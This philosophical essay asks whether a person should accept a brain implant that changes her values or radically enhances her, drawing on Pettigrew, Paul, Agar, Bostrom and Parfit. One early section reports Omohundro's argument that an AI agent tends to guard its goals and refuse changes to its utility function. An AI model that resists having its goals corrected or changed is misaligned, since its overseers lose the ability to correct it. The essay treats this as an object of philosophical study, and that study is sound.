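If the implant changes what Ada cares about, she can judge it by the values she has now or by the ones she would have afterwards. Every personally transformative experience raises this problem, including those that teach a person nothing new. Emigration is an ordinary example. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) describes research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they join. Someone who would dislike the new country by their present values might love it by the values they would acquire there.

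Conflicts between present and later beliefs are easier to resolve because both sets of beliefs aim at the truth, so Ada can treat her successor's opinions as evidence. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that her successor's utilities aren't evidence in the same way, at least if values are subjective. If Ada learns that her successor will love opera, she hasn't learned that she is wrong to be bored by it now.

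### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture to AI researchers, contains a well-known argument for judging by present values. A change to a system's code affects everything the system does afterwards, so a change that makes it faster benefits it forever, while a change to its goals may make it behave badly forever by its present standards. Omohundro gives the example of an arsonist who tries to persuade a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. If the agent agreed, it would destroy what it had wanted to protect, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

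A popular thought experiment applies the same reasoning to a person. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want anyone to be killed and expects that he would murder people if he took it. It makes no difference to him that his later self would be pleased with the results.

Gandhi doesn't need to care about keeping his values for their own sake. Suppose guards will lock him in a cell for life whatever he does, and a donor will save a thousand people if he swallows the pill. His present values then favour swallowing it. Omohundro lists three similar exceptions for machines, one of which comes from Carl Shulman. An agent might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them. It might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if they take up a lot of storage. The third is an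 agent with a very strange goal, such as maximising the time during which its stored utility function equals zero.

Goal preservation is therefore a tendency with exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, so a designer could in principle build an agent without this one. But it would be a mistake to do so by having the agent score each future with the utility function it would have in that future. The water program could then rewrite itself to give every outcome the highest possible score, and it would rate an empty reservoir as highly as a full one. Similarly, in an example of Pettigrew's, a person can either reduce the oppression in the world or come to accept it, and later contentment would count in favour of both.

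### When present values seem the wrong judge

Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman shows how far a person might go to protect their present values. The nobleman is a socialist who will one day inherit large estates, and he expects wealth to weaken his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and asks his wife not to let him revoke it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist.

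Most people probably sympathise with him. But the argument for present values supports just as strongly a young monarchist who fears that university will turn him into a socialist, and who signs his future estates over to the tsar. If we admire only the first nobleman, it is mainly because we think his ideals are better, not because he held them earlier in life.

Ordinary moral growth creates the same difficulty. A man who grew up despising foreigners might turn down a job abroad because he expects to make friends there and lose his contempt. By his present values, losing it would be a change for the worse. If everyone had protected the values they held at fifteen, few people would have become kinder or more tolerant.

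Some people think their own values are poor. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail gets the balance right, and he expects his preferences to move towards hers if he spends more time with her. But if he judges his evenings by how serious they are, he should stay at home instead of seeing her.

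Letting the later values decide works well for some of these conflicts and badly for others. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* compares three cases:

- Disney has built a new water park with a waiting list of twenty years, which costs £100 to join. You love water parks now but know you will dislike them by then. You should save your money, as your later values advise.
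- You are a liberal and expect to become less liberal with age. You can choose now what your country's immigration policy will be in twenty years. Here it seems right to follow your present values.
- You can accept a dream job that starts in twenty years on the other side of the world. By then you will care more about a friend you would have to leave. Both sets of values seem to matter.

According to the post, which self should decide depends on the kind of value involved. We value a water park only while we are there, so the self who goes should decide. We value friendships as parts of our whole lives, so every self from now on should have a say. If we think something is objectively right or wrong, we have to rely on our present judgement.

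This is a sensible division, and it would let Ada ignore a change in her taste in music while taking seriously the risk that she would stop caring about her brother. But it doesn't help with moral growth, because the man who despises foreigners presumably thinks his contempt is objectively justified, so he would rely on his present judgement of foreigners even though that is where his judgement is worst.

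### Shared values and values about values

Ada might look for something that she and her successor both want. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers rollercoasters to steam trains at twenty and steam trains to rollercoasters at ninety. On one view, this person's underlying preference for physical pleasure has stayed the same, and only their body has changed. This view is much less plausible for adopting a child, because it is hard to name one steady preference that would make a person avoid parenthood beforehand and prefer it afterwards.

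Shared values can also be irrelevant. Gandhi might still prefer vegetarian food after taking the pill, but that wouldn't help him decide whether to take it.

Higher-order values, which concern what one wants to value, are more useful. Giang's higher-order values support his plan to spend time with Gail, and Gandhi's rule out taking the pill. If the present self judges by these values, people can improve by their own standards, because they have to approve of the change in their values but don't have to prefer its results by their existing tastes.

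Pettigrew raises two objections to giving higher-order values more authority. First, they often change along with a person's other values. A new parent will probably also be glad to have a parent's priorities, so the present and future selves' higher-order values conflict too. Second, it is unclear why higher-order values should have more authority. If they conflict with a person's ordinary values, the person could remove the conflict by changing either. A prison guard might wish he felt less pity for the prisoners, even though the pity is the better guide.

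### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew himself proposes combining the values of different selves. *Choosing for Changing Selves* compares a person to a corporation made up of all their past, present and future selves, with the present self as its current chief executive. The present self decides on behalf of the corporation, using its own credences and a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

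Suppose Ada's present and later values give these scores:

| | Staying as she is | Accepting the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 6 | 3 |
| Later values | 2 | 9 |

Let w be the weight of her present self, so that her later self has a weight of 1 − w. The averages are:

Staying: 6w + 2(1 − w) = **2 + 4w**

Changing: 3w + 9(1 − w) = **9 − 6w**

Staying scores higher than changing when 2 + 4w > 9 − 6w, or w > 0.7. With equal weights, staying scores 4 and changing scores 6, so she should accept.

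This calculation lets the changed Ada score both options. Pettigrew's method lets a self score an option only if that self would exist under it. If Ada's values would stay the same without the implant, the self who values her present life at 2 would not exist if she stayed as she is, so staying is worth 6. Staying is then better when 6 is greater than 9 − 6w, or when w is greater than 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, Ada should therefore accept the implant under the first method but refuse it under Pettigrew's.

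Past selves can count too, and Pettigrew suggests that Ada may owe something to those who made sacrifices for her. She may also give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values. These considerations don't determine exact weights, so two reasonable people with the same scores could make different choices.

Giving a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's prevents a fanatical future self from taking over the decision. With fixed weights, if Ada's successor valued the implanted life at 900, Ada would have to accept unless her present self had a weight of at least 0.997. In an example from Pettigrew that is close to the Russian nobleman, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. The younger Fernando shouldn't give in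 just because the retired one will feel strongly. If weight falls with distance, a more extreme preference has less influence. The same rule lets Gandhi almost disregard the killer's enthusiasm, but it also lets the man who despises foreigners almost disregard the views of his more tolerant successor.

Using the average also assumes that a score of 9 means the same for both selves. Decision theorists usually measure an agent's utilities by assigning any two numbers to her worst and best outcomes, then finding which gamble between those two she considers as good as each outcome in between. Doubling all the later Ada's scores, to 4 and 18, would therefore not change any of her choices, but it would raise the first threshold from 0.7 to 0.82. Halving them would lower it to 0.54. Giving both selves the same scale from 0 to 100 would assume that they can care equally strongly, but an implant might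 change how strongly she can care. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question. The encyclopedia also reports Paul's objection that the method treats a future self as a third party, when the chooser wanted to know how to see that self as her own.

Another weakness is that the result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, a man assigns a value of 2 to being the parent of a girl called Sophie and 1 to not adopting her, now and at two later times. As he learns whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, he will usually come to prefer whichever he thinks she is. If he treats "I adopt Sophie" as a single outcome, its average value is 2, so he should adopt, but if he separates the introverted Sophie from the extroverted one and weights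 his three selves equally, the average falls to 0 and he shouldn't. Pettigrew replies that one should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any past, present or possible future self cares about. Ada would struggle to do this, because her successor might care about things she has never thought of.

### How well people foresee their own changes

These calculations also require Ada to predict her later values with and without the implant. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson presented evidence in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people underestimate how much they will change even in ordinary life. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personalities, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how theirs would change over the next ten.

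The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people a decade older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. Across the age range, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago today.

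The 40-year-olds might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of one group of Americans twice, about ten years apart. They concluded that mistaken predictions explained much of the gap. That check covered personality, so it is weaker evidence about values, which matter more to Ada.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that a prediction of no change can be rational. Suppose Ada rates her own generosity at 5 out of 7 and thinks it equally likely to be 4 or 6 in ten years. Her best guess is 5, even though she is certain her rating will change. Averaged over many people, such guesses would look like an illusion. This is a serious objection to comparing predicted scores with remembered ones, but it doesn't explain why people would pay so much for the distant concert. Brian Haas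 and Kazufumi Omura later found a smaller gap between remembered and predicted change among Japanese people than among Americans, so the size of the effect also depends on culture.

Even a modest effect would matter for the present-self rule, because Ada's values will drift with or without the implant. The score of 6 for staying could then be as uncertain as the score of 9 for changing.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

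Ada's being glad afterwards would be only weak evidence that the implant was good for her, because the implant could make her glad either way. Suppose 95% of people approve of a good change afterwards, and 90% approve of a bad one because it alters their standards. If Ada begins with a credence of 0.5 that the implant is good, learning that she will approve of it should raise this only to 0.51. Learning that she will regret it should lower it to 0.33, since regret is twice as likely after a bad change.

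The philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked in 2009 why "I'll be glad I did it" seems a good reason for some choices and a terrible one for others. In Pettigrew's version of a bad case, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Clearly she should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait.

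According to Pettigrew, the reasoning mistakenly ignores Deborah's present preference for a healthy child and makes the wrong comparison. It relies on how a later self would rank both options, when what matters is how good each option would be for the self who lived with it. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. You will prefer chocolate either way, but you should obviously take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

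Later regret doesn't settle the choice either. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. A change in standards can produce regret as well as approval, so she needs to know what caused either response.

The problem is worse when someone else causes the change. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad it did so. His approval is sincere, but it doesn't show that the government respected his autonomy. Likewise, a company that sold Ada's implant could point to thousands of sincerely happy customers, but their approval wouldn't show that the company had respected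 their autonomy.

### Big decisions, commitment and aspiration

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that any calculation could settle such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she used "big decisions" to mean irreversible choices that transform a person's core beliefs and desires. She thought people could make these choices reasonably, even if not rationally, by reducing the break with their old lives and keeping a way out. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. This is good advice for Ada if surgeons can switch the implant off and her successor would be willing to let them.

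In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that themselves transform the chooser. Ada's operation would be a transforming event. One of Chang's examples of the second kind is Gauguin's decision to leave his family and paint in Tahiti, which made him someone committed to his art above all else. Chang holds that a person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing to it.

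According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chang allows commitment to create reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle what to do. Without that limit, anyone could justify jumping off a cliff by committing to it. Ada could therefore commit herself to a life with the implant if the case for it were about as good as the case against. But her commitment couldn't make up for a serious risk to her brother, and she might no longer hold it after the operation.

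Agnes Callard's account of aspiration fits moral growth better. A person who wants to appreciate wine can't yet say what is good about it, but vaguely senses that there is something to learn. Callard calls the reasons for starting to learn "proleptic", because they anticipate values that the learner has only begun to grasp. Present values can thus guide a change without fixing its result. Giang is an aspirant, but Gandhi would not be one if he took the pill. Ada might be one too, if she already cared about strangers and wanted an implant that would help her care more. The man who despises foreigners doesn't aspire to tolerance, so if he improves, it will be for reasons he doesn't yet have.

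### Judging a change by wellbeing

Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, judges a change by how well the person's life would go, whatever they now want. Hawkins's example is Sharon, a painter with severe recurrent depression who has come to see her illness as a burden that comes with her talent. A drug would end the depression but alter her personality, and she would give up art. She would find other work just as fulfilling and form the lasting relationships that her illness now prevents. Refusing would fit Sharon's present values, but Hawkins thinks the drug would be good for her.

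Sharon would suffer less, achieve more and have people who loved her. Others could observe much of this, so the case doesn't rest on her later approval alone.

The same standard seems to go too far in the case of Chloe, whose life is going fairly well. A scientist offers to erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. If only future wellbeing matters and the procedure works, she should accept, but most people think she shouldn't. Hawkins doubts that theories of identity can explain why, because under those theories Sharon might also become a new self after treatment.

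Hawkins appeals instead to how much each person would lose by changing. Chloe would lose her friends, projects and perhaps her career, and would need years to replace them. Her new life would have to be good enough to make up for those years and still be better than every less drastic option. Sharon is young and has less to lose, since her depression already disrupts her work and relationships.

How much this explains depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure counts, Chloe's transition costs would be low, because she could skip the slow work of making friends and look for easier pleasures. They are much higher if long friendships and absorbing projects are good in themselves. Hawkins accepts that starting again could still be best for someone whose present life is miserable. The standard covers only what is good for the person who changes, and Hawkins sets moral questions aside.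 Gandhi might live very happily as a killer, but he refuses the pill because of what would happen to everyone else.

### A patient who chose between two states of mind

Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a real conflict of this kind in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his brain, and the stimulation helped him move but also made him manic. He ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs didn't help. When his doctors turned the stimulation down enough to end the mania, he could think clearly but was too disabled to leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved both the mania and the disability.

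He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on. His doctors judged him competent to decide only while it was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it on and moved to the psychiatric hospital.

The doctors deferred to his decision with the stimulation off because he could then understand and weigh the alternatives. They weren't favoring the state that came first, since he had already been living with the stimulation on. If they had asked him while he was manic, his approval might have been a symptom of the mania.

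His choice also shows that a person can approve of a future self without trusting its judgement. He accepted that he would become someone who couldn't safely manage his own money, and that he would live a restricted life in which other people made many of his decisions. He could accept this partly because his doctors could switch the stimulator off and ask him again, whereas Ada might have only one chance to answer.

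## Radical cognitive enhancement and the survival of the person

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that enhancement is usually good for people but that they can have too much of it. His *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, and opposes radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond it. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) lists the benchmarks from Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010): Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. An implant that let Ada reason about as well as Einstein would be moderate, and one that put her as far above Einstein as he was above a small child would be radical. Some cases fall in between, such as a drug that lets a sprinter run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, but Agar's argument concerns the clear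 ones. The rest of this section assumes that Ada's implant is radical.

### Agar's case for staying roughly as we are

Agar argues for rating enhancements by what human beings value, which he calls the "anthropocentric ideal". The alternative, which he calls the objective ideal, rates them only by how much they increase a capacity. Agar thinks members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. An implant could therefore double Ada's reasoning ability and still leave her with less of what is valuable to a human being.

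Agar is especially worried about transformative changes, which alter a person's mind or body in a way that warrants a significant change in how they evaluate experiences, beliefs or achievements. Because the new evaluations are warranted, the changed person need not be confused. Suppose Ada is proud of a mathematical proof that took her a year to find. If the implant let her find such proofs in seconds, she would be right to think the old one trivial. She might also find her friends' conversation as limited as most adults find a toddler's. She could be content and miss none of this, but by her present standards she would have lost a great deal. Agar concludes that if we fully understood radical enhancement, we would prefer to stay much as we are.

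Ada's later contentment would be weak evidence against Agar, but he still has to show that her losses would outweigh her gains. That depends on some uncertain predictions. For example, Agar and Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, both expect that people who did not age would develop an extreme fear of death that restricted their lives. Blackford finds this speculative, and suggests that de Grey's admitted fear of driving may be a personal quirk. We already know what ageing does to people, and Blackford thinks it perverse to complain that stopping it would impoverish us.

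### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defends nearly the opposite view. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being whose healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman in some way could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside risks, costs and effects on society, so Ada could accept both claims and still refuse the implant because the surgery was too dangerous.

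Bostrom considers a dispositional theory of value, which offers one way for Ada's present values to support a life that she could appreciate only after they had changed. On this theory, roughly, something is valuable for Ada if she would value it once she was perfectly rational, had all the relevant information and knew the thing fully at first hand. A young child cannot see why adults value romantic love so much, but that is no evidence that love will be worthless to the child later. Bostrom suggests that we may all be in the child's position with regard to posthuman emotions.

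Nobody has first-hand knowledge of posthuman life, so Bostrom treats the people closest to it as the best available judges. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Old people are also better placed than young ones to judge whether life at ninety is worth having. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. As for cognition, Bostrom's impression is that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. If greater ability is worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly at its upper limit.

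Bostrom admits that gifted musicians may have become gifted because they cared unusually strongly about music from the start. Agar also needs only that the value runs out, or that the drawbacks begin to outweigh it, somewhere well above the human range, where there are no judges to consult.

A deeper problem is that "knowing the thing fully at first hand" may require new values. The child comes to appreciate romantic love partly because puberty brings new desires. If Ada could know posthuman life fully only by acquiring posthuman standards, anyone applying the theory would be consulting her successor's values and calling them hers. By the same reasoning, someone could tell Gandhi that he would value killing if he knew what it was like to enjoy it. The theory needs some way to distinguish experience that informs a person's values from experience that replaces them.

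Bostrom's example about sleep offers a better reply to Agar. Humans have good reason to sleep, but that doesn't give them a reason to remain creatures that need sleep. Many of the things Ada would lose may be similar. If she values hard puzzles because they stretch her mind, she could replace them with harder ones. Her love for her brother is different, because she wants to keep loving him in particular, not just someone. Bostrom allows for such cases. He describes a man called Bloggs, whose wife does not want him to become posthuman. Bloggs might be so committed to her that becoming posthuman would be bad for him overall. Ada's commitment to her brother counts against the implant only if the implant would weaken that commitment. If her love stayed intact, she could probably look after him better with the implant.

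### The reversal test

Some reluctance to change may be a simple mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review evidence of status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some already had a much more reliable supply than the others. Of these, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

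Bostrom and Ord propose a test for people who think that increasing some quantity, such as intelligence, would be bad overall, which is to ask them whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything nearby in either direction. Few possible levels can have this property, so they need to explain why the present one does.

Ada presumably does not want to reason worse than she does now. If she also thinks that reasoning better would be bad for her, she has to explain what is so good about her present level, which she owes to her genes, her schooling and some luck. She could point to the danger of the surgery or the trouble of finding new friends. These drawbacks of changing her level could justify refusing, though they do not make her present level better in itself. LessWrong's *reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord conceding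 that people can often meet this challenge.

She could also say that she is attached to the mind she has. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. They set such attachments aside because they are asking whether enhancement would have good consequences overall, and that judgement should not rest only on personal likings. But Ada is deciding about her own life, so her likings count.

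Suppose a ten-point rise in her reasoning score would be worth 5 to her for what she could do with it, but any ten-point change would also bring a loss of 8 because she is attached to her current mind. The rise is then worth 5 − 8 = −3, and a ten-point fall is worth −5 − 8 = −13. She is right to reject both, and she has not misjudged the value of intelligence. But the same attachment would lead her to turn down any improvement worth less than 8, and she would have been just as attached to a different mind if she had been born with one.

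The second version of Bostrom and Ord's test can help her find out how strongly she is attached to her present mind. Suppose a disease is about to dull her mind, and a small implant would exactly make up for the loss. She accepts it and stays as she was. Years later the disease clears up by itself, so her reasoning will rise above its old level unless she has the implant taken out. If she would have it taken out, she does want to keep the mind she has. If she would leave it in, her objection to enhancement probably came from either a dislike of the act of changing or a bias.

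Both versions of the test work best for a quantity that can go up or down. An implant that changed what Ada cared about would not move her along such a scale, and "coming to care about different things" has no obvious opposite for her to consider. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof.

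### Which traits people protect

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive abilities. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), the researchers first had people rate how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. People rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. They generally rated emotional traits as more fundamental than cognitive ones.

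People were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental. They were more willing to take a pill for concentration than one for social comfort, and the concern they mentioned most often was authenticity. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

These results fit the idea that people protect what they see as their real selves. They are also uncomfortable, because people identify with kindness more closely than with any other trait, and there is little obvious reason to refuse more of it. Perhaps the participants thought they were already kind enough, or felt that kindness from a pill would not be their own.

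Their reluctance also weakened when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. Interest in improving fundamental traits rose, and the preference for improving less fundamental ones disappeared. If Ada's surgeon told her that the implant would "release the thinker you have always been", she might approve of a successor she would have rejected under another description. If her approval depends on how the implant is described, it is a poor test of whether to trust that successor.

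The later paper *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* found in two studies that neither anxiety nor the main personality traits predicted who would accept cognitive enhancement. It did not compare fundamental and less fundamental traits, as Riis and colleagues had, so it does not bear directly on their findings.

### Present values that welcome change

Blackford agrees with Agar that no values bind us regardless of what we want, and finds it plausible that people can only choose by their present values. But Blackford denies that this favors staying as we are. Someone's present values could include a wish that those values never change, but few people seem to have such a wish. Many are dissatisfied with human limits, and this need not come from contempt for humanity. LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who wrote a book on the ethics of gene therapy,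 simply want people to be less violently aggressive. Many people also welcome some change in what they value, as when they decide to become parents or doctors.

So the present-self rule can permit a radical change if the present self is open to one. But if Ada were open to any new values, she would have to approve of a successor like the murderer Gandhi refuses to become. Her openness needs limits, which can only come from her other present values. She might be open to new tastes in music and new ambitions, but not to indifference towards her brother. Blackford similarly says that enhancement should not undermine the empathy that holds societies together.

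Blackford also points out that if our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would develop, they might have prevented changes that we now welcome. This is awkward for the present-self rule, because it suggests that people sometimes improved only because they could not foresee the results of what they approved.

Radical enhancement differs from parenthood in that nobody has tried it. A medical student can watch doctors at work and get some idea of how the job changes people. Blackford, borrowing a distinction from Agnes Callard, compares the student's choice to aspiration, and radical enhancement to the adventure of a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself". Adventures can be worth having, but radical enhancement would be an unusually risky one, so Blackford recommends approaching it through moderate enhancements.

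### Whether Ada would still be there

So far we have assumed that Ada will be the person who enjoys or regrets the implant. Aristotle doubted this about a more extreme change. He thought that a friend who became a god would no longer exist to enjoy it, even though this might seem the best thing to wish for a friend. *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) applies the argument to people who want to become posthuman. If they would not survive the change, they are wishing for their own destruction and for someone else to take their place.

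Walker's main concern is consent. People may usually take risks with their own bodies that they may not take with a child's. But if Ada does not survive the operation, she has agreed to die and to let the surgeon use her brain to make a new person, who has not consented. Her right to control her own body does not obviously extend to that.

Walker replies that Aristotle may have assumed that a person must remain a member of the same species. Against this, Walker imagines a patient whose disease slowly destroys his body while doctors replace each part, eventually including his neurons, with artificial parts that work in the same way. He seems to everyone who knows him to be the same man, though he is no longer biologically human. Walker also suggests that people could survive a radical change if it happened gradually. Even a sudden change might be survivable. Walker imagines a species called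 *Homo lamarkian*, whose babies turn overnight into adults who already know their language and culture. It does not seem wrong for members of this species to say that the baby and the adult are the same individual.

These examples weaken the claim that radical change must destroy a person, but they do not show that Ada would survive. We would probably let the islanders count the adult as the same individual partly because every member of the species develops this way and the baby had no plans or memories to lose. Walker accepts that the question needs further work.

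Bostrom makes a similar comparison with human childhood. An adult has far greater abilities than the infant they once were, and very different desires. If our standard for survival is loose enough for the infant to survive growing up, it is probably loose enough for a human to survive becoming posthuman. If the standard is too strict for the infant to survive, failing to survive in that sense is not a misfortune, because nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

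This is a strong argument against treating every large change as a kind of death, but adults usually have more to lose than infants do. Bostrom seems to recognise this, and lists conditions that would make a person's survival more certain. Among other things, the person should keep their old abilities, memories, relationships and many of their basic desires, and should freely choose each step. Ada's implant might well meet the condition about memories, but nobody can tell her whether it would meet the one about desires.

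### Theories of what a person is

Whether Ada survives depends partly on what she is. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, describes three main theories:

- According to the psychological continuity theory, a person is essentially an overall pattern of memories and other mental features. Ada survives if enough of the pattern does, even if chips replace her brain.
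- According to brain-based materialism, a person is essentially the material of the body and brain. Ada survives if the implant leaves her brain in place, but not if it takes over from it.
- According to the no-self view, there was never a self to survive. Someone who holds this view might still want to build a superintelligent successor because they value intelligence in itself.

Many advocates of merging with machines hold a version of the first theory in which the pattern is like a computer program. Schneider illustrates a problem with it using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He looks forward to his new life, but when the scan is over he is still lying in the scanner with his tumour. The android has his pattern too, and both claim to be Jake, but they cannot both be him. One could repair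 the theory by requiring that a person also follow a continuous path through space and time, but then the man in the scanner is Jake and the android is only his replacement.

Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves could end their lives without realising it. Ada's usual sources of evidence could not rule this out. If the operation replaced each patient with someone new, the new person would have the old one's memories and would sincerely report having survived. Ada should therefore expect such reports whether or not the original patients survived, so even a thousand of them would not settle the question. Earlier patients can still tell her a good deal about whether the implant works and whether people like it.

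### The dilemma about identity

Derek Parfit thought that people worry about survival in the wrong way because they assume there is always a definite answer to whether some future person will be them. He thought this could be true only if people had something like an indivisible soul, and he did not believe that they do. He compared a person's survival to a nation's. England after the Norman conquest of 1066 resembled the earlier England in some ways and not in others, and once we know all of these, there is no further fact about whether it was the same country.

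Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose technicians upload your mind to one computer, and this is as good as ordinary survival. Now suppose they also upload it to a second computer. The two uploads are different people, so they cannot both be you. Neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so it seems that neither is you. But it would be absurd to fear the second upload as if it were death, because the first upload is just as it would have been without the second. On this view, what matters is how strongly a future person is connected to you by memories, intentions and character, and these connections matter less as they weaken.

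Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that the usual case for becoming posthuman fails because it relies on two contradictory views of what a person is. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, say that people should become posthuman to escape death and enjoy a better life. This assumes that it matters greatly whether the posthuman is really you, which, if Parfit is right, makes sense only on the ordinary view of personal identity. But when transhumanists explain how a person could survive having their brain replaced by a computer, they say that a person is just a pattern, which is Parfit's view.

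Transhumanists could accept Parfit's view but deny that it makes survival less important. Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes and then learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. That person should keep valuing cubes and start to value such solids. Weir replies with someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary purple quartz. That person can reasonably lose interest. Which comparison fits depends on whether people value survival because they believe in something like a soul, and many people who have never believed in souls are still afraid to die.

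Transhumanists could instead return to the ordinary view, on which a person could in principle survive any change. But then nobody could check who had survived, because natural science cannot track souls. Transhumanists could also stop promising survival and say only that psychological connections are worth preserving. Weir thinks all these replies lead to much less radical enhancements, since people who care about the connections will want to keep as many as they can, and people who believe in souls will not want to risk losing theirs.

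Weir's dilemma concerns replacing the whole nervous system, so it is less pressing for an implant that works alongside Ada's own brain. If Parfit is right, Ada's life without the implant also consists of nothing more than connections between earlier and later stages, and these will weaken over the next forty years. His view may therefore give her less reason to care about living on, with or without the implant. To compare the two options, she needs to know how much more the implant would weaken these connections than time alone would.

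### Becoming more of a self

Enhancement could also strengthen some of what makes a person a self. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer argues that being a self requires some degree of coherence, self-knowledge and control over one's own behaviour. All three come in degrees, and ordinary adults could have more of each. Kammerer imagines a philosophy professor, Truffle, who sincerely believes that all races are intellectually equal but can't help judging white students' essays more favourably. He installs software that hides students' names and replaces phrases that might reveal their race. His behaviour then fits his considered beliefs much better, so Kammerer counts him as slightly more of a self.

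The gain in control and coherence seems real, but the gain in self-knowledge is more doubtful, because Truffle is still biased and the software only keeps the bias from showing. Kammerer also accepts that the same technology could enslave people if a government or a company controlled it. Ada's implant could make her more of a self if it brought her impulses into line with her own considered aims, but she might seem just as coherent if it brought them into line with the manufacturer's.

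Kammerer's account does not depend on any theory of what makes someone the same person over time. Ada's successor could therefore be more of a self than Ada and still not be Ada. This would be good for the successor, but Ada would not benefit unless she survived.

### Non-survival and distrust

Suppose Ada becomes convinced that she would not survive the operation. It might seem that she should then trust her successor even less, but her successor would be no worse at reasoning and no less devoted to her brother than before. The difference appears if she scores her own life separately from her brother's care, again with invented numbers:

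| | Ada's own life | Her brother's care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays as she is | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| She accepts and survives | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| She accepts and does not survive | 0 | 50 | 50 |

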